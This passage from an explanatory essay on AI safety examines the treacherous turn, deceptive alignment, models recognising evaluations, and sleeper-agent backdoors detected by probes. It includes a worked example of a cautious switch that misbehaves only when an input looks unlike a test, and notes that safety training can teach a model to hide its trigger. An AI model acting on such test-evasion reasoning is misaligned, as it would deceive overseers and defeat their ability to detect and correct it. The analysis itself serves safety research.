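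In two of these cases, the model initially lost the same amount, 0.004, when the harness changed. The predicted gains after training were 0.085 and −0.009, and the observed gains were 0.085 and −0.001. Judged by the initial loss alone, the two changes would have seemed equally bad. The method requires knowing the ceilings, which the researchers could calculate only because the tasks were small.

### The treacherous turn

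The order of the fields was an accidental cue that changed most of the outcomes, although it carried no information about the task. A more worrying possibility is that a capable AI system behaves well because it recognises that it is being observed, and stops when it recognises that it is not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one such case, the treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and turns against its developers once it is strong enough to succeed. The argument depends on several premises, and the evidence for them differs.

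The treacherous turn argument assumes that the system has a goal other than the intended one. Goal misgeneralisation shows that training with a correct reward can produce such a goal. But that goal is not enough for a treacherous turn, which also requires concealment. The CoinRun agent did not conceal its tendency to run to the right, which became apparent the first time somebody moved the coin.

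The goal must also cover what happens after the current episode ends, because otherwise the system would gain nothing by waiting. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, lists this as a condition for what they call deceptive alignment. It is uncertain how often training produces such goals. The games described above give no evidence on this, because an agent that pursues cheese in one maze at a time would behave the same way with or without a longer-term goal.

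The system must understand its situation well enough to see that revealing its goal would lead its developers to retrain it or shut it down. It must also expect this threat to end, since otherwise it would have to behave well indefinitely. Language models learn from large amounts of text about AI development, so they probably have access to the required knowledge, though they may not use it in this way.

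Finally, the system must be able to detect when the threat has ended and be capable enough to act on that information, so its behaviour depends on a cue. If a treacherous system identifies the cue reliably, we would expect it to behave as well in tests as a trustworthy one, and more tests of the same kind do not help to distinguish them. If it sometimes misidentifies the cue, some tests will expose it.

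The conclusion holds only if all these premises do, so doubt about any one of them makes a treacherous turn less likely. Even so, prediction from past behaviour has a real weakness, because the record could be good for the wrong reason.

### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured part of what the last premise requires. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to estimate the probability that each one came from an evaluation. Given one random item of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation higher 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a group of humans. Later models may well do better.

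A model that distinguishes tests from real use with 83 per cent accuracy could still have a cautious switch, which triggers misbehaviour only when an input looks very unlike a test. Suppose that the model's estimates for tests and for real use follow two normal distributions of equal width, and that it misbehaves only when its estimate passes a threshold that just 1 per cent of tests would pass. It would then misbehave in about 16 per cent of real cases. It would probably be detected before long, because over 300 tests with independent errors it would have a 95 per cent chance of misbehaving at least once. If its errors are not independent, for example because all the tests share an obvious format, it could pass many more.

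A model that can recognise a test may still behave no differently in one, as is often true of people. To show that recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change it and observe the effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports such an experiment. When researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests. This suggests that recognition contributed to the model's good behaviour, although suppressing representations can have other effects too.

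Mu and colleagues' web agent changed its behaviour drastically when the order of the fields changed, which can be explained without assuming that the agent recognised a test. A difference between behaviour in tests and in use is therefore not by itself evidence of a treacherous turn.

### Why a switch need not slow down first

A cue can change the controller's rule without the gradual loss of stability that produces critical slowing down. Suppose a controller for the plant x → 1.2x + u sets u = −0.7x, or u = 0 when a cue is present. Deviations halve at each step until the cue arrives, then grow by 20 per cent per step. Because the rate of decay stays constant until the cue, the variance and autocorrelation recorded before it show no sign of the change.

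A neural network may blend the two rules instead of switching between them. If w is the weight on the second rule, each step multiplies x by 0.5 + 0.7w, and the loop becomes unstable when w passes 0.71. Suppose that w depends on the strength c of the cue as

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − 0.5))).

Recovery now slows as the cue gets stronger, but the constant k affects how easy the slowing is to detect. For w to rise from 0.05 to 0.71, c must increase by 0.19 if k = 20 but by only 0.019 if k = 200. An engineer who tested the cue in steps of 0.1 would probably see the slowing in the network with k = 20 and miss it in the one with k = 200. The engineer would also have to know which cue to vary.

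### Internal evidence and the traces of training

An analyst could in principle use a network's activations to detect a switch before it happens. The analyst would want to know whether the network represents the cue, whether that representation affects its actions, and what the network would do if the cue were present. The maze study shows how to investigate the first two questions by recording and editing activations. Editing the cue's representation might also answer the third without waiting for the cue to occur.

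The clearest test so far used models with a switch that researchers had built in. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave harmlessly when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the harmful behaviour. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a linear formula applied to these models' activations could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. This is good evidence that a switch can leave a clear internal sign, but weaker evidence about switches that arise by themselves, because deliberately training a model on one cue may make the sign unusually easy to find.

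The opening-bracket shortcut in the 18 bracket networks is a natural example of a dormant rule. Nobody trained the networks to use it on unfamiliar strings, and it had no detectable effect on familiar ones. A network can therefore contain a rule that ordinary tests do not reveal, without deception or any other premise of the treacherous turn.

Sceptics of sudden switches reply that training changes a network's weights in small steps, so a system that ends up hiding a different goal should first go through stages in which it hides the goal badly. Developers would see these early attempts and respond. A system that is only beginning to recognise tests would also make many mistakes.

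Li and colleagues found traces of this kind in many one-layer networks that ended up counting. At an earlier stage, these networks' answers to the test strings had matched the opening-bracket shortcut. Weight decay also seemed to remove the shortcut, since 18 of 30 one-layer networks kept it when trained without weight decay and none did when trained with it.

But the researchers found the traces only because they tested saved versions of the networks on strings outside the training regime. The training score would not have shown them. Networks that learned the nesting rule often settled on it long after their accuracy on familiar strings had levelled off, so their behaviour outside the regime was still changing.

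Developers can also respond badly to early evidence of a switch. In *Sleeper Agents*, training against the harmful behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their cue more precisely, so they misbehaved less in tests but kept the switch. The sceptics are probably right that a gradually trained system leaves evidence behind, but if developers use that evidence only to correct the visible behaviour, they may remove the evidence without removing the switch.
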